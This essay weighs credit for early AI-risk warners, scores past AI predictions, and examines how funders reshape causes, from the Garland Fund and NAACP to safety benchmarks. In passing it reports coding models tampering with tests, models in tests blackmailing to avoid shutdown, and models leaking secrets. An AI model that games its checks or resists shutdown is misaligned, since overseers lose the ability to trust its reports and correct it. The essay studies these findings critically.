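The evidence for this is shaky. According to Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, the first burglary experiment had only 49 usable participants, and their dislike of the refuser was not statistically significant, though it was in the next experiment, with 117 men. When other researchers repeated the experiment online, the 75 participants again liked the refuser less, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Reinhart (2017), who uses the data from this repeat to teach statistics, reports in *Resenting moral rebels* that 20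 people judged an obedient participant and 55 judged a refuser, after writing about either their values or what they had recently eaten. Monin objected that the repeat had replaced an eight-minute essay with a short online question. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels* records a second failed replication from 2023.

If the effect is real, then when an engineer leaves an AI company because the work seems too dangerous, the colleagues who stay are more likely to resent it than a donor who never worked there. Those colleagues' opinions may still matter a great deal, because they write references and review papers.

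### When is it fair to give a warner little credit?

All of these mechanisms could deprive a deserving person of credit, but they could work the same way on someone who deserved none. Take Ruth Hale, the invented lift repairer who warned that hackers could stop lifts. If she had written only that modern lifts would end in disaster, she could have claimed success after a fire, a snapped cable or a hack, but the brake designer who read her newsletter would not have known what to change. If she had warned that network signals weaken lift cables, she would have been right that networked lifts were dangerous but wrong about why, and her remedy, thicker cables, would not have stopped a hacker.

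Later entrants may also do the most important work. If Anders Holm, the professor, had shown how the attack worked and designed a cheap defence, he would deserve a good deal of credit even though Hale came first. Rowland and Molina, for example, worked out the danger of gases that Lovelock had already detected.

An early warner may also not have changed anything. *Leading The Parade* compares some researchers to a person walking at the front of a parade, who seems to be leading it. If that person turned down a side street, everyone else would probably continue along the route. If someone else would have given the same warning a year later, the early warner gave the world one more year to act. That year can be very valuable when factories are releasing a poison, but it is worth little if nobody uses it.

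The same test applies to entrants. If Holm had turned down the $5 million, another professor would have taken it, so his contribution may be small too. Someone who works on a problem alone is generally harder to replace than someone who joins many others, and this is one of the better arguments for giving early warners more credit than they usually get.

### What does one correct warning prove?

Suppose 1,000 people each issue one warning. Half are careful and half are careless. Careful people are right 20% of the time and careless people 2% of the time, so the careful half produces 100 correct warnings and the careless half 10. If all you know about someone is that their warning came true, the chance that they are careful is 100 out of 110, or 91%, up from 50% before you knew that.

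If careful people are instead right only 6% of the time and careless people 4%, the careful group produces 30 correct warnings and the careless group 20. The chance that a correct warner is careful is then 30 out of 50, or 60%. In this case, unlike the previous one, a correct warning is only weak evidence of good judgement.

In general, a correct warning multiplies the odds that its author is careful by the success rate of careful people divided by that of careless people. This ratio is 20 ÷ 2 = 10 in the first case and 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 in the second. It tends to be high for a precise and surprising warning, because careless people rarely hit on one. It is close to 1 for "Something will go wrong with AI", since almost anyone could have said that and been right.

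At the first pair of rates, each failed warning multiplies the odds that someone is careful by 80 ÷ 98, or about 0.82, so the effect is small until failures accumulate. If only one of a person's ten warnings was correct, the chance that they are careful falls from 91% to about 62%. If only one of twenty was correct, it falls to 17%. Readers of a newspaper profile that describes only the success would have no way to tell these people apart.

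Even the careful people in the first case are wrong four times out of five, but it can still make sense to listen to them. For example, it is worth spending $1 million to remove a 20% chance of losing $100 million. A warning that turns out to be wrong therefore shouldn't count against the person who gave it, as long as they had good reasons and did not claim to be certain.

Nobody knows how often warnings turn out to be right, partly because existing counts of false alarms leave out warnings that no institution took up. Rewarding people whose warnings come true, without counting failures, would also encourage people to issue as many warnings as possible. Markets partly solve this problem. A commenter on Hanson's essay gave the example of Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American housing before the crash. Many others copied him, but his trades proved he was early, and his earlier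 record as an investor suggested he had not just been lucky. Someone who warns about AI on a mailing list leaves a dated record, but usually has nothing at stake and no agreed way to settle who was right.

### How have early claims about AI turned out?

The people who worried about AI before 2017 made many different claims, and some of those claims have done much better than others.

| Claim | Source | Result by late 2026 |
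|---|---|---|
| AI systems will find ways to score well without doing the task | Amodei, Christiano and colleagues, 2016 | Borne out |
| Making powerful AI safe will take longer than building it | Shane Legg, 2008 | Borne out so far |
| Machines with very different goals will try to protect themselves | Steve Omohundro, 2008 | Partly borne out, mainly in artificial tests |
| An open-source project could bring about the singularity by 2010 | Yudkowsky, 2000 | Contradicted |
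| A small charity could build the first superhuman AI | Singularity Institute, 2001 | Contradicted in practice; large companies lead the field |
| AI will improve in one sudden leap | MIRI, before about 2016 | Contradicted so far, though a leap could still come |
| A superhuman AI with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity | Bostrom, 2003; Yudkowsky, 2008 | Untested |

The clearest success is the claim that AI systems would find ways to score well without doing the intended task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera. Language models that write software have since done something very similar by tampering with the tests meant to check their work. The prediction was specific and gave researchers something to study before the problem became common.

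Omohundro's success is harder to judge. In tests, AI models have resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, as one would expect from his argument. But in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a computer kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, so someone who had seen the film could have made the same prediction without careful reasoning. Omohundro also gave a reason, that staying switched on serves almost any goal, but the tests do not yet show that this is why the models behaved as they did. They might have been imitating the human writing they learned from, which has many characters who threaten people to save themselves. If so, Omohundro was right about the behaviour for partly the wrong reason, and different training might remove it.

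Yudkowsky set the 2010 date as an enthusiast's target rather than a warning, but it still counts against his early judgement of how close the technology was and who would build it. Legg has been more accurate about who would build it. He expected whoever put safety first to lose the race, and the companies now in front have not waited for anyone to solve the safety problem.

Some claims are hard to score because people disagree about what they meant. In his paperclip story, Bostrom argued that a machine might understand perfectly what people want and still pursue a different goal. Many readers took the story as a prediction that a clever machine would misunderstand simple requests. Chatbots usually understand such requests well, so Bostrom can look wrong, but that doesn't settle whether a machine that understands what people want will pursue it.

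Bostrom and Yudkowsky should neither gain nor lose credit yet for their claim about extinction. The successes in the table make it somewhat more plausible, because a machine that cheats and resists shutdown is more worrying than one that does neither. But they don't show that such behaviour would kill everyone, which depends on how powerful AI becomes and whether people learn to control it. Humanity's survival so far doesn't refute the claim either, since it concerns machines more powerful than any that existed when it was made.

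Seven claims are far too few to estimate anyone's success rate, and these are among the ones people remember. A fair count would cover every dated prediction on the old mailing lists, including those by people who later lost interest and are now forgotten.

If early warners are judged by their failed warnings, sceptics should also be judged by their failed reassurances. The 2009 panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion have not been refuted, but the common objection that the danger was too distant to work on now looks weak. Andrew Ng made his remark about overpopulation on Mars only seven years before ChatGPT was released.

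## How does institutional money change the concern it supports?

Funding can change the demand behind a warning, even when the warning is correct. Ruth Hale, the invented lift repairer, wanted manufacturers to keep lift brakes off the network. Once the Marlow Foundation starts to fund lift safety, her demand could weaken in four ways.

Marlow might fund a milder version of the concern. It could pay a group that asks only for better passwords. That group could then hire staff and come to speak for the whole concern, while Hale kept asking for what she had always wanted. Comparing what funded and rejected groups asked for before they applied would show whether this had happened.

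Hale might also change her demands to win or keep a grant. Her public demands would then shift around the time of the grant, while in her private letters she would still favor the old ones.

A professor who has studied worn cables for twenty years might start calling this work lift safety in the titles of new papers while still running the same experiments.

Finally, professional standards might replace Hale's methods. She learned about brakes by talking to other repairers, but a university centre needs controlled tests and peer-reviewed papers. The centre would drop questions that nobody can test in a laboratory, even if Marlow wanted them answered. If professional standards caused the change, laboratories with very different funders would change in the same way.

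*A Lightning Strike of a Lineage* (Bhargava, 2026) describes the charge by some critics of philanthropy that foundations set out to block deep change and that their grants tame the people who demand it. Yet in one of the most closely documented cases of a funder redirecting a cause, the money came from a man who wanted to destroy capitalism.

### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

Charles Garland at first refused a million-dollar inheritance because he thought the system that produced it was unjust. In 1922 the money went into the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. Garland told its directors not to try to control the policies of the groups they funded.

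*The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis, 2019) argues that the Garland Fund's directors moved the NAACP from fighting lynching to fighting segregated schools. Megan Ming Francis calls this "movement capture", in which private funders use their influence to shape the agenda of vulnerable civil rights organisations. She read the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 and counted mentions of racial violence, education, labour and voting. Racial violence came first every year until 1931, after which education rose sharply. The count shows when the board's attention shifted but not why, since a board with a new education grant would naturally discuss education more.

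The letters and memos are better evidence. The fund's first grants to the NAACP, about $3,400 in 1922 and 1923, paid for publicity against lynching. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the fund's only black director, sent the other directors five recommendations, listing the campaign against lynching first and a fair share of school money last.

In May 1929 the fund stopped accepting applications and decided to pay only for projects that its own directors or committees sponsored. That October a committee that included Johnson proposed a campaign of about $300,000 for equal rights, including $10,000 for work on lynching, the smallest item in the budget. The following March Morris Ernst, the fund's treasurer, complained that Walter White of the NAACP was taking too long over a cheaper version. White answered that Ernst's wishes were hazy, but that if Ernst spelled them out, "I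 will give you what you want". He later sent a draft following Ernst's suggestions and said he had "no pride of authorship". The directors approved the final plan by six votes to five. It offered $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing, and no longer included a campaign against racial violence.

The NAACP was in a poor position to refuse the Garland Fund, because no foundation had supported it before and no earlier donor had given it as much as $1,000.

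The legal historian John Fabian Witt disagrees about who captured whom, arguing that the NAACP's leaders quietly redirected the fund's money to an agenda they already had. Dan Ernst (2020) summarises the published exchange in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, Witt (2025) adds that the school cases were part of a plan to help black workers organise, by educating them and bringing tax money into their communities. Adams (2025), in *The Radical Fund Behind Brown*, quotes Johnson and White telling the fund that black workers did not dare to organise, that "mere money" could do little about it, and that an NAACP campaign could create the conditions for bolder action.

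Francis replies that calling the change strategic ignores how unequal the two sides were. A group that badly needs money can write a persuasive case for whatever a funder will fund, so a proposal is weak evidence of what the group wanted. But White's letters are ambiguous too, because he may have resented Ernst's vague instructions more than the subject of education.

Francis argues convincingly that the fund helped push lynching off the list. Lynching came first in Johnson's memo but was absent from the final plan, and the fund had taken control of project design in between. Her explanation of why only education remained is weaker. The 1930 plan had four subjects. The Depression then shrank the grant to $10,000, and the NAACP's own lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, recommended spending it all on schools because it was too small for two campaigns. The NAACP kept bringing school cases until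 it won *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, long after the grant. It also tried again to win a law against lynching, but most of its resources still went to school cases. By then its lawyers had years of experience with those cases, so professional habit may have sustained a focus that began with the grant.

The case also shows that capture does not always make a cause more moderate. The Garland Fund's directors looked down on the National Urban League for its business ties and preferred the NAACP because it was militant. As an example of funding that did moderate a cause, Francis cites Robert Allen's 1969 account of how Ford Foundation grants moved the Congress of Racial Equality from black power towards black capitalism.

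### Why cancer researchers followed the money

Sometimes a funder does not need to press anyone. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), Joan Fujimura studied how American laboratories came to concentrate on oncogenes, normal genes that can start to cause cancer. She interviewed researchers, students and officials, and observed laboratories. She defines a scientific bandwagon as many people and organisations committing their resources to one approach to a problem.

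The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had no funding category for oncogenes before 1983. That year it listed 54 projects worth $5.5 million, and by 1987 it listed 648 worth $103.2 million. Some of the growth may come from officials and applicants getting used to the new label, but Fujimura found that much of the work did change. One graduate student, who had been studying immune cells, remembered his professor's advice as "There's the funding, go for it." Early oncogene researchers had also made their tools easy to use, and any laboratory could order the standard genetic probes for little more than the cost of shipping. A student could finish an experiment quickly, publish it and learn techniques that both universities and companies wanted.

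The officials had their own reasons to support oncogene research. The National Cancer Institute had spent almost $1 billion on a programme to find viruses that cause human cancer, and critics considered it a failure. Oncogene research had grown partly out of that programme, so the institute's director could call the money well spent. He also told Fujimura that nobody in Congress understood the term "molecular genetics", but that congressmen paid attention when he told them they carried cancer genes. He acknowledged that chemotherapy research had lost about 30% of its funding in six years, and attributed the loss to scientific reasons.

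Relabelling, real changes in research and changing professional standards can all happen together. Fujimura thinks that by 1984 people were joining oncogene research mainly because others had, while the journal *Science* still called the evidence about human cancer circumstantial. Oncogenes turned out to matter in human cancer, so a bandwagon can produce useful research. But a senior scientist complained to her that young researchers avoided fundamental problems because they needed quick results to win grants.

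AI safety has changed in a similar way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave researchers questions they could test on existing systems, and Coefficient Giving has said its grants are larger partly because such experiments have become much easier. A young researcher would have good reasons to choose them over MIRI's mathematics regardless of what donors preferred. But donors had preferences too, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy asked outside academics to judge MIRI's papers. Professional standards and funders' choices both favored the experiments, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the change.

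### Does a safety score measure safety?

Researchers can also relabel results. If a company's larger model scores higher on a safety benchmark, the company can advertise ordinary technical progress as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines the practice it is named after and presents a test for benchmarks that make it possible. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had released the statement on extinction, so the criticism came from inside the field.

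They collected language models' scores on twelve tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined these into one capability score, using the weighted mix of tests on which the models differed most. For 26 chat models, it accounted for about 71% of the variation in test scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

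Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the models' capability and safety rankings agree. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the gap between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety, the squared gaps add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8, or 80%.

Ren and colleagues treated any correlation under 40% as low. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, either with the combined capability score or with each other, as their description can be read both ways. MT-Bench, which grades conversations and which researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 79% correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, had a 62% correlation. Scores on both also correlated with the amount of computing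 used in training, so a developer could climb either ranking by building a bigger model.

The test identifies benchmarks that cannot separate the effects of special effort on safety from general improvement. A high correlation does not prove that safety work is useless. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, which would produce the same pattern, and more capable systems may really cause fewer accidents. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

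Later evidence is more mixed. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) still says that safety scores often track general capability, but cites earlier analyses as support. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of failures in AI agents, finds that capability and safety are only partly correlated. It reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general improvement would predict.

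Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.69 (2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527), higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

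The link with capability also depended on how Wang and colleagues scored the same answers. When they gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, the correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71. When they counted only how often models recognised safe records, it was 0.16, although it had been 0.85 for the first nine models they tested, which shows how small samples can mislead. On a separate test of whether models would blackmail people or leak secrets, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. A funder who wants to pay for safety therefore needs to know which behaviour a score measures, and whether the score improved more than it would have just from using a larger model.

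### Who may call their work AI safety?

The dispute over what "AI safety" means is also about who can compete for research funding. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend a broad definition that covers any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, because people could then compare projects on their merits. They also want both researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophes to take part in political discussions about safety, because how a field is defined affects whom governments treat as experts.

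*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that if people equate safety with preventing extinction, those who doubt that risk may also resist sensible safety measures. The paper reviews 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and finds much work on everyday failures. The largest group dealt with errors and oddities in data, which can make a system misclassify its inputs. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including whether a machine would let people correct it.

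Their method partly determined that result. They searched for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", so a paper on mislabelled pictures could qualify if it mentioned the need for safe AI. They acknowledge that they also left out the online forums where people worried about extinction publish much of their work. The review shows that the field is broad if it is defined broadly, but it doesn't establish whether the field should be defined that way.

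Victor Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on exactly what it means. An American executive order could put civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons under the same heading. This vagueness becomes a problem when someone has to decide whether a particular system is safe. Wang points out that a model could satisfy a Californian bill about mass casualties and still fail a White House standard that covered discrimination.

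A broad definition also makes relabelling easier. The label "nanotechnology", for example, became broad enough for nearly every science department to use. Ren and colleagues would instead limit AI safety research to goals that can be measured separately from general capability. Suppose a team improves driverless cars' vision in general, which helps them recognise pedestrians. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count this as safety research if the aim was to prevent deaths, but Ren and colleagues would probably call it capability research even if it saved many lives.

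Changing the definition of AI safety would not necessarily redirect much funding. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks in its 2026 call for people to found new AI safety organisations. A researcher who studies biased hiring software could call that work AI safety and still not qualify for the grant.

### Do AI companies benefit from talk of extinction?

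Some critics think concern about existential risk from AI has served the companies it accuses. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares these companies with cigarette makers, who from the 1950s answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives draw attention away from present harms in a new way, by talking about enormous future ones. In his view, this makes discrimination look minor and makes the companies seem like the only ones able to control the technology.

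His main evidence is timing. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes. The open letters came next. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning about extinction, and in the same speech she praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. He says she later pushed to weaken much of the act. He thinks executives saw how well the story worked and used it, not that they agreed on this in a secret meeting.

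The concern is much older than the AI companies. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a catastrophic "dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines improved. Some people who now hold the concern are among the companies' most determined opponents. MIRI wants governments to halt the most advanced work. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants speed limits on AI, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. Political committees funded partly by Meta and by people in the AI industry have campaigned against people who share such views, which would be odd if the concern mainly helped the industry.

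Kayser-Bril could reply that a company can profit from an idea it did not invent, and can welcome talk of extinction while fighting any law based on it. That is plausible, and he is right that the companies did not pause. But the pause letter came from a non-profit, and many who signed it ran no AI company, so the companies' failure to pause does not show that those signatories were insincere. The timing also fits the release of ChatGPT, which alarmed politicians for other reasons. Lobbying records would be better evidence, because they should contain the argument if companies used the risk of extinction to oppose rules on discrimination.

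### Rules to keep funders independent

AI safety funders have begun to deal with the more obvious conflicts of interest. On 22 October 2026, Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures, the foundation of its main donors, would by default keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. Because they also fund work on AI policy, they will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they don't lose money if a rule hurts an AI company. Manifund cites the charity as saying the shares could total hundreds of millions of dollars by late 2027, though their value is uncertain.

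The rule removes the most direct motive for protecting such a company, but others remain. Coefficient also gives the malaria charity ordinary grants, so a rising share price would still help a cause it cares about. The rule also doesn't address personal ties. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, for example, involved housemates and a future brother-in-law.

Astralis is stricter about its funding. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. It says it has well over a dozen donors and none dominates. This matters because it is considering work on company oversight. However, its policy rules out donations from Anthropic's staff, who may soon have a great deal to give. By contrast, the backers of Britain's Alignment Project include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

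Neither rule would have protected the NAACP, because the Garland Fund's directors worked without pay and had no financial stake in school desegregation. They changed the NAACP's plans because they believed in their own. Garland had told the directors to leave grantees' policies alone to prevent this kind of interference, but they stopped following that instruction within seven years, when their money was running low and they felt they had achieved too little with it.

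The Survival and Flourishing Fund's difficulties in 2026 were about what grantees say in public. The company that runs its grant rounds said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work likely to "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. Some of the fund's evaluators objected to how the round was run, grants were late, and the company did not pass on some applications evaluators had recommended. In October the fund also withdrew support from a researcher over public statements it found objectionable.

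The fund's refusal to pay for calls to violence is easy to defend, but its rule against inflaming debate is much vaguer. A group that depends on the fund might, without being asked, soften an accurate but angry criticism of an AI company to be safe. No grant database would record the change, though comparing the group's drafts with what it published might reveal it.

The company also invited nine outside organisations to comment on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The nine include the Center for AI Safety and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, which work in the same field as many applicants. The company says the panel has no veto and that its own earlier messages wrongly suggested it did. It has named only four of the organisations, so a rejected applicant may not be able to find out whether a competitor advised against the grant.
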